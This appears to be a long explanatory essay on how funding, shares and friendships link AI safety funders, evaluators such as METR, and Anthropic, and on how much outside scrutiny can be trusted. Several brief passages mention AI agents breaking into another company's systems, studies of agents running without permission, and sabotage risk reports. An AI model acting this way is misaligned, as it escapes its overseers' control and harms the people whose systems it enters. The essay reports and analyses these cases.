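The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion and is on course to give $2 billion in 2026.

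Online accounts of Coefficient's AI spending conflict, partly because some mix AI safety with the global health and animal welfare work it also funds. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts AI safety at $336 million of the $2.8 billion Coefficient gave between 2017 and 2024, or about 12%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay, gives $336 million as the total for AI safety in one place and for all causes in another, and the second use can't be right.

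Because the field is small, 12% of Coefficient's giving makes up an estimated 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, according to the essay. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their makers. It reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded it $36,566,000, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That grant was more than a tenth of what Coefficient had spent on AI safety between 2017 and 2024. An organisation this dependent on its main funder can hardly ignore what that funder thinks.

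Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and he attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report in which the couple's spokesman said they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Longterm Wiki instead dates a transfer of $500 million in shares to November 2025. The gift removed the couple's private interest in Anthropic's success. But if the nonprofit pays for AI safety work, the researchers it supports now have a reason to want the shares to rise.

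Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has granted $150 million since 2019, and is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its scoring method, among other projects. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Anthropic has consistently come first in these ratings, but SaferAI has cut the company's score from 2.2 out of five to the equivalent of 1.7. The cuts are some evidence against favouritism. First place is harder to interpret, because an unbiased rater would also put Anthropic first if it were the most careful company.

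Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. The valuation has since risen fourfold but the pledge only threefold, so either the earlier estimate of the founders' holdings was too high or new shares have diluted their stake.

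The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional briefing, values the stake at roughly $220 billion, based on a funding round in March. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and one of its main areas of work is helping society withstand the risks of AI.

TNW argues that this makes outside scrutiny of AI depend on the value of AI companies, since a fall in their shares would cut the budget for examining them. The field suffered a similar loss, of about $32 million a year in grants, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Coefficient is less exposed, because most of its money so far has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That may become harder to say if Anthropic's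 founders and staff choose Coefficient to distribute their gifts, as many people expect.

### METR and the $7 billion

METR's published list of donors includes the Audacious Project (a fund run by the conference organiser TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute and some wealthy individuals. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient appears, but the list ends with "many others", so either could still be a donor. However, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022 and that METR then deliberately looked for money elsewhere.

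Bass also claimed that Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares and that they make up most of its assets. He may be right, though the couple's spokesman wouldn't confirm who holds them. The most recent tax return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before either date given for the transfer. If the foundation now holds shares worth the $7.7 billion that Bass reported and its other assets haven't changed, the shares would make up about 49% of the total.

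Even then, METR's dependence would be diluted at each step. A rough measure of it is

share of the evaluator's income from a funder × share of the funder's wealth in the company

Suppose an evaluator gets 10% of its income from a foundation that holds half its wealth in Anthropic shares. If those shares became worthless and the foundation cut its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose 5% of its income. An evaluator that got 90% of its income from the foundation would lose 45%. These percentages are invented, but Bass's argument would apply better to an organisation like Redwood than to METR.

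METR has some weaker ties to Anthropic's shareholders, though none amounts to employment. It accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. It thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, according to GIC (2026), another investor. It receives money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine gifts from donors METR doesn't list. AI companies also give it extensive free access to their models.

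Bass also doesn't make clear what he thinks METR would do to protect the shares. He wrote that it can't afford to disrupt Anthropic's growth, which suggests that it would play down the dangers of AI. But he also wrote that alarm about AI makes Anthropic's models look impressive, which suggests that METR would exaggerate those dangers. Since a reassuring report and a frightening one would both fit his theory, neither could be evidence for or against it. Moskovitz told the *Times* that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". That would be an odd thing to say if he were trying to raise the share price, although he had already given the shares away.

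### Shares, salaries and friends

Safety researchers inside the companies have a more direct stake than any outside evaluator, because their employers pay them partly in shares. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Equity is more likely to bias a safety researcher's view of whether her company should exist in its present form than to bias her report on a particular test. If she owns $5 million in shares and finds a flaw whose disclosure would lower the price by 2%, publishing it would cost her $100,000, and few single findings would move the price of a $1.5 trillion company even that much. But if halting work on the next model would halve the price, arguing for a halt would put $2.5 million of her money at risk.

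This is one argument for paying safety staff in cash. A researcher on a cash salary would lose nothing when the share price fell, and she wouldn't forfeit unvested shares if she resigned. But her salary would still stop if the company dismissed her, and the company would have to pay much more cash to match what her colleagues have made from shares. Her resignation would also persuade fewer people, because she would have given up less. The case for cash seems strongest for the few people who decide whether a model is safe to release, because one of their decisions could cost the company billions and the company could afford the extra cash for such a small group.

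However, staff don't have to keep all the shares they receive. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth, and Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. Keeping shares after a chance to sell them suggests that an employee expects the company to grow, which can't be inferred from the employer's decision to pay in shares.

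Friendship and marriage also link the funders and the companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He led work on the version of its safety policy published in February 2026, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the groups that might review it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient's grants since he left.

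Many of these people met through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes that do the most good for each dollar. That February, nearly thirty Anthropic employees registered for one of its conferences in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. People also move between the organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who once worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff, and Ryan Greenblatt is too. Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when OpenAI brought him in, along with two METR researchers, to investigate how its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

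These ties may make a reviewer go easier on a friend, but they could also narrow what reviewers test for, even when no one is doing a favour. People who have argued about AI in the same circle for ten years tend to worry about the same dangers. A reviewer from that circle may test strictly for an AI that deceives its makers, but never think to test for something that would worry a bank regulator or a nurse.

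### Four accusations

Critics cite these ties in support of several accusations, which have different consequences if they are true.

| Accusation | What would be wrong | What could still be right |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings serve as advertising | Companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful | Warnings from people with nothing to sell |
| Companies want rules that shut out rivals | The rules would protect large companies from competition | The claim that AI is dangerous |
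| Talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms | Attention and money go to the wrong problem | The danger, and the speaker's sincerity |
| Safety research lends companies respectability | The companies look more responsible than they are | The findings of individual studies |

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a version of the advertising charge in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that both people who predict AI will destroy humanity and those who predict it will save humanity exaggerate what it can do. In October 2026, Alexander responded to this kind of argument and said that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the 2024 survey of AI researchers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on the methods behind modern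 AI.

Alexander claims a little more than his evidence supports. He gives no matching figure for company staff, so the survey can't show that the two groups are equally worried. He also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to warn about AI, so Bengio is the better example. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so he has an interest too. Still, people with no AI product to sell share the fear, and advertising can't explain their concern.

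He also argues that the companies' leaders believed this before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of a debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risks of superintelligence while he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said publicly that he feared an arms race between AI developers. This is good evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell Claude, Anthropic's model. But the company could still use a sincere belief as advertising, since it can choose which beliefs to publicise and when.

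The likely audience for such advertising is investors. They are paying for future models that nobody can try yet, so a founder who says those models might overpower humanity is also telling them how much the models might be able to do. A customer can try a model before paying for it, and would learn little from a warning about extinction that she wouldn't learn from a week's use.

The second charge, that companies want rules to shut out rivals, comes mostly from people who oppose regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, and Bass repeated the accusation a year later. Anthropic does want regulation, and it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety laws. But it also endorsed California's SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with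 more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to the small rivals it supposedly wants to shut out.

The industry also does not act as one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded Leading the Future, a political group that fights strict AI laws. The suspicion of capture is harder to dismiss for proposals to slow development. By late September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all endorsed finding ways to "pace" the most advanced work. A slowdown that applied to everyone could keep the leading companies ahead for longer, whatever their reasons for wanting it. Someone could accept that AI is dangerous and still want people outside these companies to write the rules.

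Bender made the distraction charge in 2023 with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues, after thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future risks and ignored real harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. Unlike the advertising charge, this one can be tested directly, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more.

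Those experiments measured what individuals worry about just after reading headlines. One problem could still crowd out another in a legislature, which has limited hours, or at a foundation, which has a limited budget. Coefficient's $336 million for AI safety could have paid for work on biased hiring software, but it might equally have gone to malaria nets, so it is weak evidence that anybody meant to distract the public.

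The charge about respectability has the longest academic history. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies had funded research in order to appear socially responsible, influence which questions scientists studied and find sympathetic academics to promote. The Abdallas argued that technology companies' funding could serve the same purposes. Much of the funding they discussed came directly from companies, whereas most AI safety funding comes from philanthropists, but the comparison grows closer as company founders become philanthropists.

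Funders can shape the field without anyone lying or exaggerating, simply by preferring research that companies can accept. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do more things that reduce risk without slowing them down. Transformer expects groups that test models or do technical safety research to gain from Anthropic's wealth, and groups that want AI development to stop, such as PauseAI, to get little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She isn't a neutral witness, since her group wanted the money, and Coefficient may simply think a pause is unrealistic. Either motive would leave many people working out how to build AI more safely and few paid to argue against building it.

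Researchers could test for this by comparing what Coefficient's grantees recommend with what rejected applicants recommend, much as others have compared sponsored and independent drug trials. Until someone does, the respectability charge remains unproven, but it needs fewer assumptions than the other charges and best fits the funding. If safety research mainly makes companies look responsible, the public has been hearing too little alarm, which is the opposite of what Bass and Sacks want people to believe.

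### The campaign of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation brought weeks of news coverage, and one polling firm found that AI's importance to the public grew more in a week than it had over the previous year. The attacks followed quickly. Three days after Bass's post, Crozier (2026) made a similar case in the *Washington Examiner* piece *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

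*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, described a loop in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists to cover them, and public fear then strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power. Each step happens to some extent, but all of them would also happen if the danger were real. The article added that METR's chief executive had once argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government, but neither fact is a reason to doubt METR's measurements.

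The complaint about journalists is stronger. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, whose publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, places reporters at other news organisations. Tarbell refuses money from leading AI companies and their employees, but newspaper readers may not know that a safety funder helped pay for a story. Transformer disclosed its funding in its March article, which also described Anthropic's ties to effective altruism at length and quoted Elmore's accusation against Coefficient. The grant therefore did not keep Transformer from publishing criticism of its funder.

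In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) examined who was spreading the attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomsday cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that oppose AI regulation, including Leading the Future. Others, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known link to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the warnings as company hype.

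Johnston chose these accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. The sudden rise is also weak evidence of coordination, because a resignation that tens of millions of people read about would have prompted many critics to respond at once even if none of them had spoken to each other. Johnston also has a side in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and its supporters presumably want it to expose the industry's influence. But he concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

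His analysis helps in judging how spontaneous the backlash was, but not whether its claims were true. Bass was wrong to say that METR was on Anthropic's payroll, and would have been wrong even if nobody from the industry had repeated it. Readers might reasonably want to know about Karnofsky's marriage, even if they learn of it from a lobbyist.

Coxon's own independence came into question on September 24, when the media company Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had booked his interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) is a copy of the post on a conservative forum. The firm represents several prominent safety advocates, and Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources. If they were right, his statement was misleading, and the firm's help resembles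 what James Burch gave the General Electric engineers in 1976. Coxon would still have given up the same things by leaving, but listeners would have a reason to check his other statements about himself.

Both sides also pay people to repeat their messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid another creator to make with it. Obsolete reports that marketing agencies working for Build American AI, a group on the other side, offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The agencies approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid political influencers, and she wrote about the offer in *Wired*.

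## How do AI evaluators and critics keep their distance from the companies?

METR takes no money from AI companies, contrary to Kevin Bass's claim that it was on Anthropic's payroll. But it needs their help for most of its work. It tests models before their release and reads companies' internal records, and any company can refuse it access. Its rules about money are much stricter than its rules about free services, friendships and publication, probably because it can turn down a donation and still do its job.

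### METR's rules

METR now refuses money from frontier AI companies, as well as donations that their employees make or direct. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The stricter rule costs METR more in lost donations as the companies grow, because Anthropic's staff now own shares worth billions of dollars and many of them want to support AI safety. An evaluator that only wanted to look independent would find the rule expensive to copy. The rule still has a gap, because its public wording doesn't mention people who have left a company and kept their shares. METR can afford the rule for now, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It needs the money partly to hire researchers whom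 the companies would otherwise employ.

METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. When it uses a company's tokens to test that company's model, the company is mostly just supplying the product to be tested. But METR said in the earlier appeal that several companies also gave it free access for research when it wasn't evaluating anything for them, which is closer to a gift. METR could probably pay for some of this itself, but its donors' money would then go to the companies it examines.

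METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. In one report, it said that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Readers benefit from knowing about these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

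METR's confidentiality rules, which it described in February (METR, 2026), limit what its staff can say. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them that even confirming it lacks access to something can reveal information. Staff may comment on a company only from public information. They can say that a company's safety policy lacks some part METR recommends, but outside official statements they should avoid saying that the company has nothing close to a certain capability.

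Companies probably wouldn't give METR access without such rules. Attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026, though the key only worked for public models. But the rules mean that the outsiders who know most about a company are among the least free to discuss it. If a METR researcher says nothing about an unreleased model, the public can't tell whether she has seen something alarming in it. The six levels also cover METR's own funding and its relationships with companies, so it may be keeping some of its ties secret.

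METR's staff can say little on their own, so its value as a critic depends almost entirely on its official reports and on who controls them.

### How METR gained the right to publish

METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. A later statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described that work as informal pilots. The center had not tested the final version of GPT-4, and had not been able to do its own further training to see what the model might learn to do. Secrecy agreements covered all the work, so the testers had no right to share their findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect whether a company released its model. METR asked people not to say that it had audited either model.

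By October 2025 METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. For the first review, METR (2025) read unredacted internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 METR (2026) read the full version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but an outside organization that had seen them could say whether the redactions seemed reasonable.

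In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report, with an appendix listing the differences. The second version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, and METR promised a further review if the final text affected its opinions. Readers who have both versions can judge whether a company's objections improved a review or softened it.

METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than under earlier agreements, which required companies' approval for some of its reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether AI agents inside their companies could start running without anybody's knowledge or permission. They provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote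 a confidential report for each company, and each company approved what private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week early but had no right to approve.

The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR told readers about this only when it thought a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could leave the project without the public finding out if it had not yet approved the release of its information.

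The right to leave silently could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 reviews turn up something damaging, and that the company quits in 15 of those cases but never otherwise. The public would then see 85 reviews, of which 5 were damaging:

5 / 85 ≈ 6%, instead of 20 / 100 = 20%

These figures are invented, and four of the largest companies did stay to the end. But readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the project and left.

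METR said it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify to the public, since a legislator or a customer would want to know which company to worry about most.

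| Engagement | Could the company stop publication? | What could it remove? | What could METR say about the removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Yes | Everything | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could quit silently beforehand | Any private information about itself | Whether they mattered to the conclusions |
| Anthropic's terms for embedded staff, October 2026 | No | Information in set categories | Whether they were justified |
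| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | METR could freely share its main conclusions | Any private information | Whether they had occurred and whether its findings depended on them |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

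Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave a technical reason for this. The problem behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face arose well before OpenAI had a finished model, so testing the finished model would have come too late. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its agents, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is still sound.

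The writer SE Gyges thought Amodei's comparison with banking was absurd. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, for four reasons. METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. There are only about 35 of them, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR depends on Anthropic financially, through free tokens and shared funders. And Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

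The complaint about money is the weakest of these. Gyges values the tokens in the millions and points out that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that RAND passed the money on by prior understanding, but concedes that there is no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR raised in 2026, it is about 14% of the total. Even if half of the original donors' wealth were in Anthropic shares, a collapse in the share price would threaten only about 7% of the total.

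METR's small size limits how much it can monitor but doesn't prevent it from answering a narrow question well. Its autumn study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

The social ties, which METR admits to, are a more serious problem. Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing, and thinks METR as a whole might have to recuse itself by that standard. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which could test this. The firm could check for marriages, shared homes and former jobs, but it would have more difficulty measuring how much a common outlook affects which dangers METR looks for.

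METR also can't make Anthropic do anything. Unlike Kendall and Ford at the AEC's hearings, it has no legal right to question anyone, only an agreement with the company. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its conduct, but METR has the advantage of publishing what it finds, while American bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential.

METR has never claimed to have a supervisor's powers. It had already denied being an auditor, and it wrote that its May project "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Gyges's argument is therefore a stronger objection to how Amodei describes METR than to how METR describes itself. Gyges also accuses Amodei of deliberately lying to sabotage regulation, and METR of complicity for not correcting him, but the poor fit of the banking comparison is not enough to show that either accusation is true.

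A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out terms that answered some of these objections. Under these terms, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Free tokens and desks are a form of operational dependence, though evaluators probably could not work inside a company without them.

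Anthropic also gave up the right to veto METR's findings. It can still require redactions in categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the company as saying that METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic decides whether a passage fits a category, so METR's main protection is its right to object publicly, which will only help much if METR uses it when it disagrees.

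Besides METR, Anthropic has brought in the consulting firm Accenture, a commercial partner, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. The company set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support the evaluators' work and independence.

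### The redactions of November

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

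In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explained that a majority of the evidence they found most informative for that conclusion was redacted from the public version by Anthropic. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

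In this case, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. This is probably because the study began in August, under older terms. Still, anyone who had read the October announcement would have expected more disclosure in November.

Even so, METR told the public that Anthropic's private report was less definite than its public one about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR had read, put the speedup at just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated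 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but it matters whether a statement is firm or uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have found the difference between the two versions. An evaluator bent on protecting Anthropic would have had little reason to point it out, so METR's decision to do so is better evidence of its independence than any of its rules.

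The best reply to Gyges comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views and wasn't answering Gyges directly. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and there are no agreed standards. She says outside investigators should instead produce evidence and publish as much as they can. Other scientists would have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant, and they would soon notice if an evaluator went easy on a company.

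If Cotra is right, METR's friendships matter less than Gyges thinks, because readers can check its reasoning. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators published their methods, though not their prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

Her argument is much weaker for the November assessment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment on questions where experts could disagree. When a company redacts more of the evidence, it matters more who the evaluators are and who their friends are.

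Anthropic's reason for the redactions may still be a good one. Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's published evidence, which makes sense for evidence about how to monitor an AI agent. Evidence about how a company has doubled its rate of progress, however, could help its rivals go faster, which many people at METR and Anthropic fear. But a company that cared only about its commercial lead would give the same reason and redact the same pages.

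Members of Parliament also wanted to see the evidence, and on November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full report or the omitted parts, because the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

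Commons committees can take evidence in private, so Anthropic was refusing to share the evidence even confidentially, perhaps because it feared a leak. Members of Congress learned of the AEC's failed cooling tests by visiting Idaho, but Byrne's committee doesn't oversee Anthropic and has no laboratory to visit. For now, it has to rely on the word of Anthropic and of an evaluator that Anthropic chose and agrees with.

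### Disclosure, refusal and public opposition

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, agreed to keep a company's funding secret, and readers learned of it at about the same time as the company reported a high score on Epoch's test. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work, but its contract kept Epoch from saying so until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with fewer than 2% for earlier models.

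Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role either. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But disclosing the contract earlier would have done Epoch little harm, since a company has an obvious reason to want harder tests, and the secrecy made an ordinary contract look suspicious. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, even though its sponsor would not have chosen to advertise that figure. The score doesn't contradict OpenAI's from December, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and had probably let it use more computing power.

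Philosophers also faced a call in 2026 to disclose their ties to the AI industry. AI companies employ some philosophers to help decide how their models should behave, and others write about whether those decisions are sound. Disclosure may matter less for philosophy than for a test score, because a philosopher usually puts her whole argument on the page. Readers can judge it without knowing who pays her, which they couldn't do with METR's redacted evidence. Her ties are more likely to affect which questions she takes up. A reader could find no fault in her papers on how a company should train its model and never notice that she had avoided asking whether it should train one at all.

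The AI Now Institute in New York refuses all corporate money. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it in 2017, when Crawford worked at Microsoft and Whittaker at Google, so it began with some inside knowledge of the industry. It studies the power of technology companies. Laws, contracts and financial accounts are often enough for this work, so the institute needs companies' permission less than METR does. It can name a company and call for new laws without worrying that the company will withdraw its access.

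This freedom limits what AI Now can find out. It could not have discovered that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one. Regular readers also expect it to criticise large technology companies, so one more criticism will change few minds unless the evidence is new. METR's readers, by contrast, can be fairly sure that it knows something, but they can't be sure it has told them what it knows.

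The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has distanced itself from Anthropic by opposing it in public. In 2023 the Center published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. In November 2026 the Center signed a statement against Anthropic's use of safety in its branding. This doesn't fit the theory that safety groups do Anthropic's advertising. Signing may also cost the Center some of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff plan to give away.

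The signature is weaker evidence that the Center is independent of the industry as a whole. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic, for a nominal salary. The salary is too small to explain the criticism of Anthropic, and the tie doesn't make that criticism wrong. But damage to Anthropic's reputation for safety could help its competitors, so a listener would want to know about the tie before deciding how much the signature shows.

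## Can scrutiny that an industry pays for be trusted?

METR can refuse AI companies' money because donors pay for its work. Most inspectors don't have donors like that. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. AI companies have begun paying for some of their outside evaluations too. People who expected less fairness from any study involving Kellogg's would probably expect less from these evaluations as well.

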